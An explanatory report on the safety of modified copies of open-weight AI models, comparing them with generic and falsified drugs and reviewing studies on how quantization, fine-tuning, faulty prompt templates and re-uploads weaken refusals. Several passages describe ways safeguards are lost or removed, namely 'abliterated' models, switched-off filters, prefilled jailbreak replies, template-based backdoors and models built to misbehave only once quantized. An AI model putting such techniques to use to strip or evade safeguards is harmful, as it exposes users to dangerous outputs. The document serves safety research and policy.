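# Safety assurance for modified copies of open-weight AI models in weakly regulated markets

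## Modified open-weight models and the comparison with generic drugs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are well-known examples of open-weight models. People often run a derivative model, which is a version that someone other than the developer has compressed, retrained, combined with another model or repackaged. The original is the version that the developer released.

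Developers test their original models, some more thoroughly than others, for safety behaviour, which is how a model responds when a request or situation could cause harm. For instance, it may refuse to help plan a crime or warn about a dangerous dose. Often nobody repeats those tests on modified copies. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for longer. A generic drug is a copy made and sold by a company other than the originator, and patients and regulators need some reason to believe that it works as the original does. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) drew the comparison with generics for AI regulation.

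### What open release allows

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, places a developer's options for releasing a model on a scale. At one end, the developer keeps the model entirely private. Further along, it lets people use the model through an app or send requests from their own software. At the open end, it publishes the weights, training data and code. Llama and R1 sit in between. Their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code, so the common name "open source" does not really fit them. Anyone who modifies such a model lacks the materials that went into its safety training and cannot simply rerun that training after making a change.

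Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Open release lets people with far smaller budgets adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own machines without sending private data to someone else's server. The same review describes open weights as critical for low-resource regions to take part in AI development. Open models are also strong. The UK government's AI safety institute found the most capable ones four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

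### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that stage it will continue instructions for making poison about as readily as a cooking recipe. Developers then train it further on example conversations in which the assistant refuses harmful requests or responds with a warning, and on ratings of the model's own answers, until it is likely to refuse such requests. Testers usually report the result as a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. They may also count over-refusals, where the model declines harmless requests.

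The further training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and arithmetic. There is no separate safety component that a modifier could leave alone, so almost any change to the weights can in principle disturb refusals. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) review the experiments on this and conclude that safety behaviour of this kind is shallow and easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

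Companies that host models usually add filters, separate from the weights, that screen inputs and outputs. A developer can publish such filters alongside an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, can guard its hosted service for its model GLM-5.2, but those protections don't apply when somebody runs the weights on their own hardware (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

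### Quantization, fine-tuning and repackaging

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at four bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. The weights become less precise because each one is rounded to a nearby value on a coarser grid.

Fine-tuning trains a released model further on new data, often a small set from one field such as law or customer service. It can weaken the model's refusals even when nobody intends it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which harmless, commonly used datasets had this effect. A related technique, merging, combines the weights of two or more models without new training data.

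Repackaging changes the file format, the settings, the filters, the name or the prompt template, which is the fixed text that frames a user's message before the model processes it. A new template can change the model's behaviour even if the weights are unchanged, because the input no longer has the form used in training. One derivative may go through all of these changes, made by several people who have never been in contact.

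### Why tests on the original do not cover its copies

A safety evaluation tests one model file under particular settings. Toh and Jain point out that a model that passed its evaluation can have derivatives that would have failed it, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating those derivatives before people use them. With each generation of copies, the file in use differs more from the one that was tested. In most of the experiments behind this argument, people removed safeguards on purpose, using a few hundred dollars of computing, so the results show that a copy can lose its safety behaviour but not how often ordinary copies do.

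*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines a case closer to ordinary use. The study compared versions of six small models, each with about seven billion weights or fewer, at different levels of compression. In nine versions, the quality of the text held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Most of the compressed versions passed the study's safety checks, but neither the original model's test result nor the fluency of the copies' answers showed which ones had failed.

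There is also little sign that people who publish copies look for such failures. Ollama, a widely used program for running models locally, has an official library of downloadable files, most of them quantized. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested all 305 files in that library that met its criteria for size and coding ability. Seven were useless, solving at most six of 164 programming tasks, and neither the library's pages nor the files' metadata recorded any test of whether a file worked. A publisher who has not checked whether a model works has probably not checked which requests it refuses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a similar gap for fine-tuned models, which organisations may take from public hubs and reuse without repeating the original safety training.

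### Why a developer cannot recall downloaded weights

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, cut off accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model after launch. It loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights, and people were downloading them more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a large public library of models.

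In April 2024, Microsoft attempted to recall a model called WizardLM 2. Its researchers deleted the model within hours of releasing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Taking a model off a hosting platform is still a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Patching is limited because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and derivatives of the faulty version keep the fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that the misuse of open-weight models is a shared concern for governments, since the risks cross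 borders and nobody can reverse a release.

The comparison with medicines is weak on this point because anyone who has a model file can make more copies of it. A bad batch of tablets is finite, and eventually patients take it, pharmacists return it, or it expires.

### What a weakly regulated market lacks

In a weakly regulated market, product safety rules are absent or seldom enforced. Such a market tends to lack a laboratory that can test samples, inspectors who visit makers and sellers, sellers whom injured buyers can hold liable, and an office that collects reports of harm. WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) names insufficient oversight, poor enforcement and inadequate inspection among the main causes of bad medicines. It also lists long supply chains, corruption, and prices that push people towards informal sellers.

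The World Health Organization grades national medicines regulators from level 1 to level 4, with level 3 denoting a stable, well-functioning system. In August 2026 Mozambique became only the tenth African country to reach level 3 for medicines, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). Worldwide, around 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for evaluating and authorising medical products, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities* (2025).

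Those grades apply to medicines. A country with an excellent drug regulator may have nobody who can test a derivative model, and so may be a weakly regulated market for AI. Even the European Union, with its AI Act in force, partly fits this description. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected the Act's duties for general-purpose models to apply to very few downstream developers, their term for people and firms that modify somebody else's model. Poorer markets differ in that other protections, such as consumer law, professional buyers and a working complaints system, are often weak too. More of the trade also runs through informal channels, where models reach users with no accountable seller, contract or record of origin.

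### How far the comparison with generics goes

The maker of a generic drug can rely on the clinical trials that showed the reference drug to be effective, provided it shows bioequivalence. This means that its product delivers the active ingredient to the body at nearly the same rate and extent as the reference drug. A derivative model relies on the original's evidence in much the same way, since it often carries the original's name and benefits from its reputation and test scores. Generic makers must show bioequivalence before they can sell in a well-regulated country, but a person who uploads a quantized model does not have to show that the original's evidence still applies to it.

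In an appendix, Williams and colleagues compare modified AI models with generic drugs. They write that drug regulators treat any departure from an approved medicine as potentially risky until proven otherwise. A generic must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original drug. In the EU and the UK, companies can make minor changes to a drug already on the market by notifying the regulator, but they need approval before making major ones. Under a similar approach to AI, anyone who modifies a model would have to show that it still meets the original's safety benchmarks, or an agreed standard, before deploying it.

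The comparison with generic drugs fits quantized models better than fine-tuned ones. Someone who quantizes a model wants the same model in a smaller file, so it makes sense to check whether the copy is equivalent to the original. Equivalence can only be required of a fine-tuned model's safety behaviour, because the purpose of fine-tuning is to make the model behave differently.

A deeper difficulty with the comparison is that a generic copies a medicine that a regulator has already judged safe enough to sell, whereas an original model may have had no outside review, or may have little safety behaviour to preserve. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. An exact copy of GLM-5.2 would pass any test of equivalence on those tasks but would be no safer than the original.

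There is also much less evidence of harm than in medicine. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. For now, the argument for drug-style controls on copies rests more on laboratory measurements than on documented injuries.

### Substandard, falsified and openly altered copies

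A modified copy can fall short of its original in three ways, and the remedy depends on which has occurred. A *substandard* copy has lost safety behaviour by accident, because someone compressed or fine-tuned it to make it smaller or more useful and did not notice the loss. A *falsified* copy misstates its origin or contents. For example, it might carry a well-known developer's name but contain a different model, or be described as a plain conversion when the uploader has also retrained it. An *openly altered* copy comes with a notice that its safeguards are gone, and people choose it for that reason. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe*. "Abliterated" means that someone has found the internal signal associated with refusal and removed it from the weights.

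Two of the names are adapted from medicine. WHO's *Definitions of Substandard and Falsified (SF) Medical Products* defines a substandard medicine as an authorised product that fails its quality standards or its specification. Hardly any derivative model has an authorisation or a specification, so the original model's measured behaviour has to serve as the standard. Following a recipe correctly is not enough to meet that standard. When Patodiya rebuilt five of the useless Ollama files from the original weights, the rebuilt weights matched the published ones exactly, which showed that the plain rounding recipe, rather than file corruption, had ruined those particular models.

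WHO defines a falsified medicine as one that deliberately or fraudulently misrepresents its identity, composition or source. *Falsified medical products*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, makes clear that this definition leaves out intellectual property. By the same logic, breaching the developer's licence does not by itself make a copy of a model falsified, but giving a false description of its contents does, unless the error is an honest mistake. An outsider may be unable to tell a mistake from deceit.

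WHO's remaining class is the unregistered product, which no authority has evaluated for the market where it is sold. In AI, that class would include nearly every derivative model, so it would not help tell them apart. WHO's scheme has no equivalent of the openly altered copy.

AI regulators can borrow only some of the methods used to regulate medicine quality. Governments built those systems to catch substandard and falsified products, on behalf of buyers who want the real medicine and would reject the copy if they knew. Someone who downloads a model accurately labelled "uncensored" already knows that its safeguards have been removed, so a laboratory test would tell them little, and an official warning might even encourage them to use it.

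A copy's class depends on what its maker did and said, so a refusal rate alone is not enough to determine it. Two copies that each refuse one harmful request in ten may belong to different classes, and the same copy can change class when someone redistributes it. If a reseller loads an openly altered model onto phones and presents it as the standard release, the phones' owners have a falsified copy, even though the weights are unchanged since the upload.

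## How copies are repackaged and passed on

Suppose a developer releases a chat model with eight billion weights. Months later, a health worker in a small town asks a version of it about a child's fever, on a phone with no internet connection. Several people have probably handled the file in between. A volunteer converted it into a format that suits small devices, and someone else re-uploaded the converted file under a new name. An app maker or phone shop then installed it, and phone owners passed it on to each other. This route is an illustration, and the evidence is good for its first steps but thin for its last ones.

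### The developer's repository

Developers usually release a model as a repository, a folder of files on a hub such as Hugging Face. Besides the weights, it contains the prompt template, a licence and often a file of recommended sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each next word. It also includes a model card, a page that describes the model's uses, limits and test results. Some developers add a default system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, or publish a separate filter model. The hub keeps a dated history of every change.

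The original model's record is often incomplete, and later copies are unlikely to have a fuller one. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The share of downloads going to models whose makers had disclosed their training data and made it available fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

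Those percentages come from 2,875 heavily downloaded models that annotators checked by hand. The growing number of copies may explain part of the fall, because the annotators judged a derivative only by the data its own maker had added. If a copy's page mentioned no data, they marked it as undisclosed, even when the original's data was public. Originals have gaps in disclosure too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

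### Conversion to a smaller file

Developers typically publish weights at full precision, in files too large for a phone or a cheap laptop. Volunteers and small organisations then make the compressed files that people run, as Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. The usual format is GGUF, which packs the weights, prompt template and other settings into one file. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, and roughly nine in ten quantized models there used the format.

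Whoever converts a model makes several choices that can affect its behaviour. Rounding the weights can by itself make the model refuse harmful requests less reliably. The converter also puts a prompt template, possibly an outdated one, into the new file and may drop the default system prompt or the recommended sampling settings. If the developer published a filter model, the converted copy usually lacks it, because the file holds only the chat model.

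Conversion also removes the simplest way to check a copy against the original. Developers can publish a digital fingerprint of a file, a short code computed from its contents, so that anyone can check a download against it. A converted file has different contents, so its fingerprint will never match, even if the conversion was done carefully. The comparison with medicines fails here, because a wholesaler normally passes on a sealed pack with the manufacturer's batch number and leaflet inside. Converting a model is closer to manufacturing, like crushing the tablets and pressing them into smaller ones.

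A few accounts do a large part of the repackaging. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, 16.4% of downloads went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other people's models for a desktop program called LM Studio. DeepSeek's own account received 9.6% and Qwen's 4.6%. Three repackaging accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together received more than 22%. These totals include image and speech models as well as chat models.

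Longpre and colleagues describe these accounts as a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Hugging Face (2026) concluded that intermediaries now influence a meaningful part of what typical users can run. A faulty template from lmstudio-community could therefore reach more people than the same fault in DeepSeek's own repository. A safety check on that account's files would also cover many users.

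### How a wrong prompt template changes refusals

The prompt template turns a conversation into one string of text. It marks where each message starts and ends, and labels the speaker as the system, the user or the assistant. Safety training normally uses this format. Without it, a request may look less like a question from a user and more like a passage to continue, which is probably why refusals become less reliable.

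A copy can run with the wrong template for several reasons. A converter may copy the template from a similar model, or the program that runs the file may ignore the packed template and apply its own default. If a developer corrects a template after others have converted the model, the older copies keep the mistake.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured how prompt format affected three small models' compliance with harmful requests, without changing the models' weights. The researchers used 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test collection, with five prompts for each. They sent the prompts in five formats, and an automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of prompts with which each model complied.

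| Format of the prompt | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Start and end markers removed | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| Speaker labels removed | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Plain "instruction" and "response" headings | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Request with no formatting | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

The Llama model complied with harmful prompts about three times as often without its template as with it. Gemma's compliance changed much less. Qwen did worst when only the speaker labels were missing, complying with almost half of the harmful prompts, compared with about a third when it had no template at all. A partly wrong template can therefore do more damage than a missing one, and it may also be harder to notice if the model still answers ordinary questions well.

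An older experiment, in which Xie, Qi and colleagues tested five models with incorrect templates, gave almost the opposite ranking (*SORRY-Bench*, 2024). Compliance with unsafe instructions rose by 8 to 30 percentage points in the Llama 2 and Gemma models, while the Llama 3 models were hardly affected. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different model versions, test prompts and template errors. They suggest that a model's family name does not reliably predict whether it will tolerate a wrong template, so a converter would have to test the finished file.

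Neither study shows how many copies in circulation have a faulty template. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 different templates among the GGUF files on Hugging Face. Much of that variety is legitimate, since each model family needs its own template and developers revise their templates. The count does not separate revisions from mistakes.

The default system prompt can also affect how often a model refuses unsafe instructions. When Xie and colleagues added one, compliance with such instructions fell by 2 to 16 percentage points, even when the prompt asked only for helpfulness. Someone who deletes a long system prompt to make a model faster could therefore weaken its refusals without meaning to. Sampling settings that select unlikely words more often can also weaken refusals, because they give the model more chances to begin an answer it would usually refuse to give.

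### Re-uploads under a new name

Anyone can download a converted file and upload it again from another account. Such re-uploads kept WizardLM 2 available after Microsoft deleted it. The new uploader may have fine-tuned the model or changed nothing except the name. Either way, they choose the licence label and write the new model card.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied what happens to this information. They collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and arranged them in family trees, using the parent model each uploader declared. They then compared parents with their direct descendants.

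In about 15% of some 320,000 pairs of a parent model and its derivative, the two had different licences, and the derivative's was usually less restrictive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, lists prohibited uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When the licence label on a Gemma derivative changed, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, general software licences with no such terms, which removes the list of prohibited uses for users further down the chain. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal enforcement. Some models have no licence information at all. Longpre and colleagues found that these models received 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025.

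Model cards also get shorter. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording showed they were generated by software. They did not measure whether safety information survived. A short card does no harm if it links to a full one and explains what changed. Even a complete copy of the parent's card would be misleading in one respect, because its test results are for a different file.

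Original models also often list many languages, while their descendants tend to list one or a few, most often English. Uploaders choose these labels, so a model labelled as English-only may still answer in Swahili or Bengali. However, its uploader has probably not tested refusals in other languages. This matters in many weakly regulated markets, where people may question the model in a local language.

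Re-uploading also lets dishonest uploaders tamper with a model's files. Fogel and colleagues showed experimentally that altering the template alone can change a model's behaviour, and Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag their altered files. Comparing the weights with the original would not have revealed the change either, because the weights were the same. Such a file is a falsified copy if its uploader presents it as the standard release. The experiment did not estimate how often this kind of tampering happens.

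Impersonation needs even less skill, since an uploader can pick an account name that resembles a well-known developer's. Buyers of medicine can look for a registration number in countries that issue one, but people choosing a model often rely on its download count, which Fogel and colleagues describe as an informal signal of safety. Download counts measure popularity, and a faulty or falsified file can be popular too.

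### Local apps, resellers and offline sharing

Many users get their models through an app and never visit a repository. The app offers a short list and downloads the model they choose. Ollama's official library, where Patodiya found seven useless files, is one such list. An app may also apply its own template, system prompt and sampling settings, so the same file can produce different refusals in different apps.

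A reseller can also build a model into a phone, a school tablet or a customer-service chatbot and sell it under its own brand. The buyer may then not see the model's name, licence or model card. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the buyer can report the product to the seller but may be unable to find out which model it uses or whether other products use the same one.

Some commercial routes keep the developer involved. Alibaba offers Qwen through its own cloud service to business customers in markets that include Southeast Asia and Africa, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). These customers have an identifiable supplier that can add filters and replace a faulty version. But they need a contract and a working internet connection, and many people who would benefit from a local model have neither.

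Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers, who can use a phone camera to check cassava plants for disease without a network connection because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A file that small can also pass from one phone to another on a memory card or over a direct wireless connection.

Copying a file this way does not alter it, so the model still refuses the same requests as long as the receiving app uses the same template and settings. But the copy is no longer connected to the model card, the uploader's account, the history of changes or any later warning. The new owner has only the information packed into the file and a file name that anyone along the way could have changed. If the original uploader discovers a fault and publishes a correction, they have no list of people to notify.

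### Counting the copies

Hugging Face had 2.43 million public model repositories at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). By the end of November there were more than three million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a news report on the company's autumn review. In September, about one in seven new repositories, counting datasets and apps as well as models, came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. Some of these may have been made public without anyone looking at them first.

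Qwen has the most derivatives of any family, but estimates of their number vary widely. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. In August it counted more than 150,000, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), while Alibaba announced more than 300,000 the same month. The figure in the autumn review was over 170,000. Based on Hugging Face's own series, the number appears to have grown by about half in under nine months, but the total depends heavily on what counts as a derivative.

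*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It counts a model only if the uploader has named one of about 1,500 tracked originals as its parent and the model has more than five downloads. It also excludes re-uploads in GGUF and in MLX, a format for Apple computers, so that simple conversions do not inflate its figures. These rules suit the report's aim of measuring how much developers build on each model family, but they leave out many of the files that people run on their own machines, which also matter for safety.

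Even by this definition, most new copies now descend from one family, Qwen, whose share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. A weakness in Qwen's safety behaviour could therefore appear in a large share of them. It can also be hard to tell from a model's brand which model it was adapted from. 华尔街见闻 reported that most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese models.

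Less is known about how many steps separate a typical copy from its original. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations deep, such as a fine-tuned model that somebody later quantized. This figure again comes from the most popular models, and longer chains may be more common among obscure ones. It also understates how many people have handled a file, because the annotators counted further training, quantization and merging as derivations, but not a new name, template or system prompt.

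Most copies attract few users. In the summer of 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A testing programme could ignore most of the three million models and still cover nearly all recorded downloads. But that 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories, and many contain several files with different levels of compression.

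### Where the counts stop

Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Automated systems fetch some models repeatedly without anyone using them, which inflates the totals. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting each user once a day per model and, in some analyses, ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. Undercounting is harder to correct. Lambert and Brand point out that an organisation can download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it on a large scale without appearing in the data again. People also get models from other hubs, such as China's ModelScope.

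These figures exclude almost all sharing through informal channels. A shop that downloads one file and installs it on 500 phones adds one download to Hugging Face's count. If the phones' owners then share the file with friends, they add none. Neither Longpre and colleagues nor Lambert and Brand measured this sharing, and it can't be estimated from their data.

For the national figures, Longpre and colleagues assigned each download to the country where the model's developer has its headquarters. India's 3.4% share of downloads of recent models therefore represents downloads of models from Indian organisations. It does not show how many people in India use open-weight models, or which copies they have. Similarly, the count of Alibaba's 300,000 derivatives does not show whether they are used heavily or hardly at all in Lagos or Dhaka.

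## What quantization does to safety behaviour

The compressed chat models that people run on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, as Kaya explains in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). Some of these copies refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original, others refuse about as many, and a few refuse more. Some formats have a better record than others, but a copy's label does not reliably predict how quantization has affected its refusals.

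### Rounding weights to sixteen levels

A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. Sixteen levels spaced 0.1 apart cover that range exactly. A weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, the nearest level, which leaves a rounding error of −0.034. No weight in the group moves by more than 0.05, half a step. Eight bits allow 256 levels over the same range, so the largest possible error shrinks to about 0.003.

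Real files divide the weights into small groups, often of 64, and give each group its own range. The file also stores those ranges, so a "4-bit" file of this kind uses 4.5 bits per weight, or 5 if the groups have 32 weights. In two small models that Kaya measured, the rounding errors were typically about 9% of the size of the weights.

Errors of this size rarely garble a model's writing, but they can change its choice between options that are almost equally likely. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates with different probabilities. Kaya cites evidence that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. If "I can't" is only slightly more likely than "Sure" as an opening, a small error can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from the opening. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes that rounding therefore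 disturbs behaviours that a model chooses by a narrow margin, but not those it chooses by a wide one. Ferrara says this explanation fits the measurements but has not proved it.

### How the common schemes choose their rounding

The simplest quantization scheme rounds every weight to the nearest level. Three other common schemes are designed to put the errors where they do the least damage.

The k-quants found in many GGUF files give more bits to the parts of a model that seem more sensitive, so the number in a file's label is approximate. Ferrara examined a file labelled 2-bit that used about 2.1 bits per weight in one large set of layers and 4.5 in the output layer. A "4-bit" copy of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights averaged 5.2 bits per weight. Kaya's copies in Q4_K_M, a nominally 4-bit k-quant format, averaged about 5.

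AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) first runs sample text through the model to find which weights handle the largest inputs, since errors in those weights do the most damage. It scales these weights up before rounding and reverses the scaling afterwards. For example, a weight of 0.234 would normally round to 0.2, an error of 0.034. If AWQ doubles the weight to 0.468, the nearest level is 0.5, and halving that gives 0.25, which reduces the error to 0.016.

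GPTQ also uses sample text, but it rounds the weights in sequence. After each step, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on the sample text close to the original. For example, when it rounds 0.234 to 0.2, small changes to later weights offset part of the error.

All three schemes are designed to preserve a model's general performance. Ferrara points out that quantizers measure the sensitivity of weights on coding and chat text, so they do not specifically protect the weights that suppress stereotypes. The same may be true of refusals if the sample text contains no harmful requests.

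### Fluent copies that refuse less

Kadadekar's study covered 51 combinations of model and format, made up of six baseline versions and 45 copies compressed more heavily. Nine copies kept their writing quality but lost refusals. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ, although only 11 copies in the whole set did.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, did worst. Its refusal rate fell by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, although its main quality score rose by about 8 points each time. The version with three billion weights lost 21 to 23 points of refusals, and Mistral 7B lost 12 to 16. Both copies of a small Qwen model lost quality as well as refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Kadadekar's protocol rejected nine of the 11 copies.

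Q4_K_M did much better, with refusal rates moving by less than 3 points in all six models. One of the six still failed the protocol, which also covers truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals). At a nominal two bits, three of six k-quant copies failed.

The figures for the different schemes come from two ways of counting refusals. The Q4_K_M figure comes from an AI judge, a second model that reads and labels the answers. By the same judge's count, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, somewhat less than the 68 above but still far more than the 3 for Q4_K_M.

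Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign in the internal activity of the AWQ and GPTQ copies. The pattern of activity associated with refusal was almost the same in every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals, so an inspector could not have identified those copies by checking that the pattern was still there.

### Shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared three models, each with three to four billion weights, to 4-bit copies made by plain rounding to the nearest level. Kaya gave the originals and copies the same prompts, and used 8-bit copies to gauge ordinary instability.

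The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 seems to have become more sensitive to the style of jailbreak prompts without getting better at recognising harm. It complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5%). It refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as the original did.

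Qwen 2.5 changed in the other direction, but only under a different test, in which Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The original then produced harmful content for 18.0% of the requests and the 4-bit copy for 24.2%. Kaya also labelled a sample of the replies by hand and estimated a larger increase of 19 points, with a plausible range of 6 to 33.

Starting a model's reply for it measures how firmly the model refuses. Kaya notes that this is not a realistic attack on a downloaded model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. The third model, Qwen3 with four billion weights, showed no significant change in either test.

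### The pattern of the errors and their size

A 4-bit copy differs from the original by a small rounding error in each weight. Any errors of that size may have made Llama more cautious, in which case testers could expect the same shift in every 4-bit copy of it. The shift could also have come from the particular errors in this copy.

Kaya built altered versions of Llama and Qwen 2.5 with errors as large as those from 4-bit rounding but in a different pattern. Some versions shuffled the rounding errors among the weights in each group, and others replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. A mirror version reversed every error, so a weight of 0.234, which rounding lowers to 0.2, rose to 0.268. Kaya also halved and doubled the rounding errors, which would change the same weight to 0.217 or 0.166.

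The table gives the change from the original in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen 2.5: harmful content after a started reply | Llama 3.2: compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Errors halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Errors doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the errors alone does not explain the shifts. The shuffled and random versions shifted by close to zero on average, unlike the real copies. Reversing the errors kept their size but changed the sign of the estimated effect. Larger errors with the real pattern produced larger shifts. The two results for the reversed errors are uncertain on their own, but both differ clearly from the results for the real copies.

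The result is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled versions shifted by about 5 points on average in the same direction as the real copy, while the three with random noise shifted the other way. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift does not depend on the sign of the errors. With only six altered versions per model, the test also gives only a rough idea of what other disturbances would do.

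In other formats too, the number of bits is a poor guide to whether safety behaviour shifts. At the same 4.5 bits per weight, AWQ reproduced most of Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M, at 5 bits, shifted neither model significantly, but plain rounding to 5 bits did shift Qwen. Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit copy after correcting for the number of tests.

General quality was also a poor guide to safety behaviour. The version of Llama with halved errors predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, so it would probably have passed a routine quality check, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 percentage points lower.

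Quantization degrades performance on ordinary text in a somewhat regular way. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found that different methods tended to do badly on the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.82. This does not contradict Kaya, because some passages can be hard for every quantized copy even though the effect on refusals differs between copies.

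A regulator therefore could not approve a scheme such as 4-bit rounding once and accept every model quantized that way. Testing is easier than with medicines in one respect, because all downloads of a quantized file have identical weights, while tablets vary from batch to batch. A test result for one copy holds for every exact copy run under the same settings.

All these results concern ordinary quantization, but someone can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization.

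### Stereotypes in compressed models

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested whether compression makes models more likely to rely on stereotypes. They used 12,148 multiple-choice questions that do not contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is always that nobody can tell. For example, a question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them is forgetful.

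The researchers put each question to three models five times, at five levels of precision, and selected the questions on which the uncompressed model never chose the stereotype. The table shows how many of these questions got a stereotyped answer at least once after compression.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
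| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

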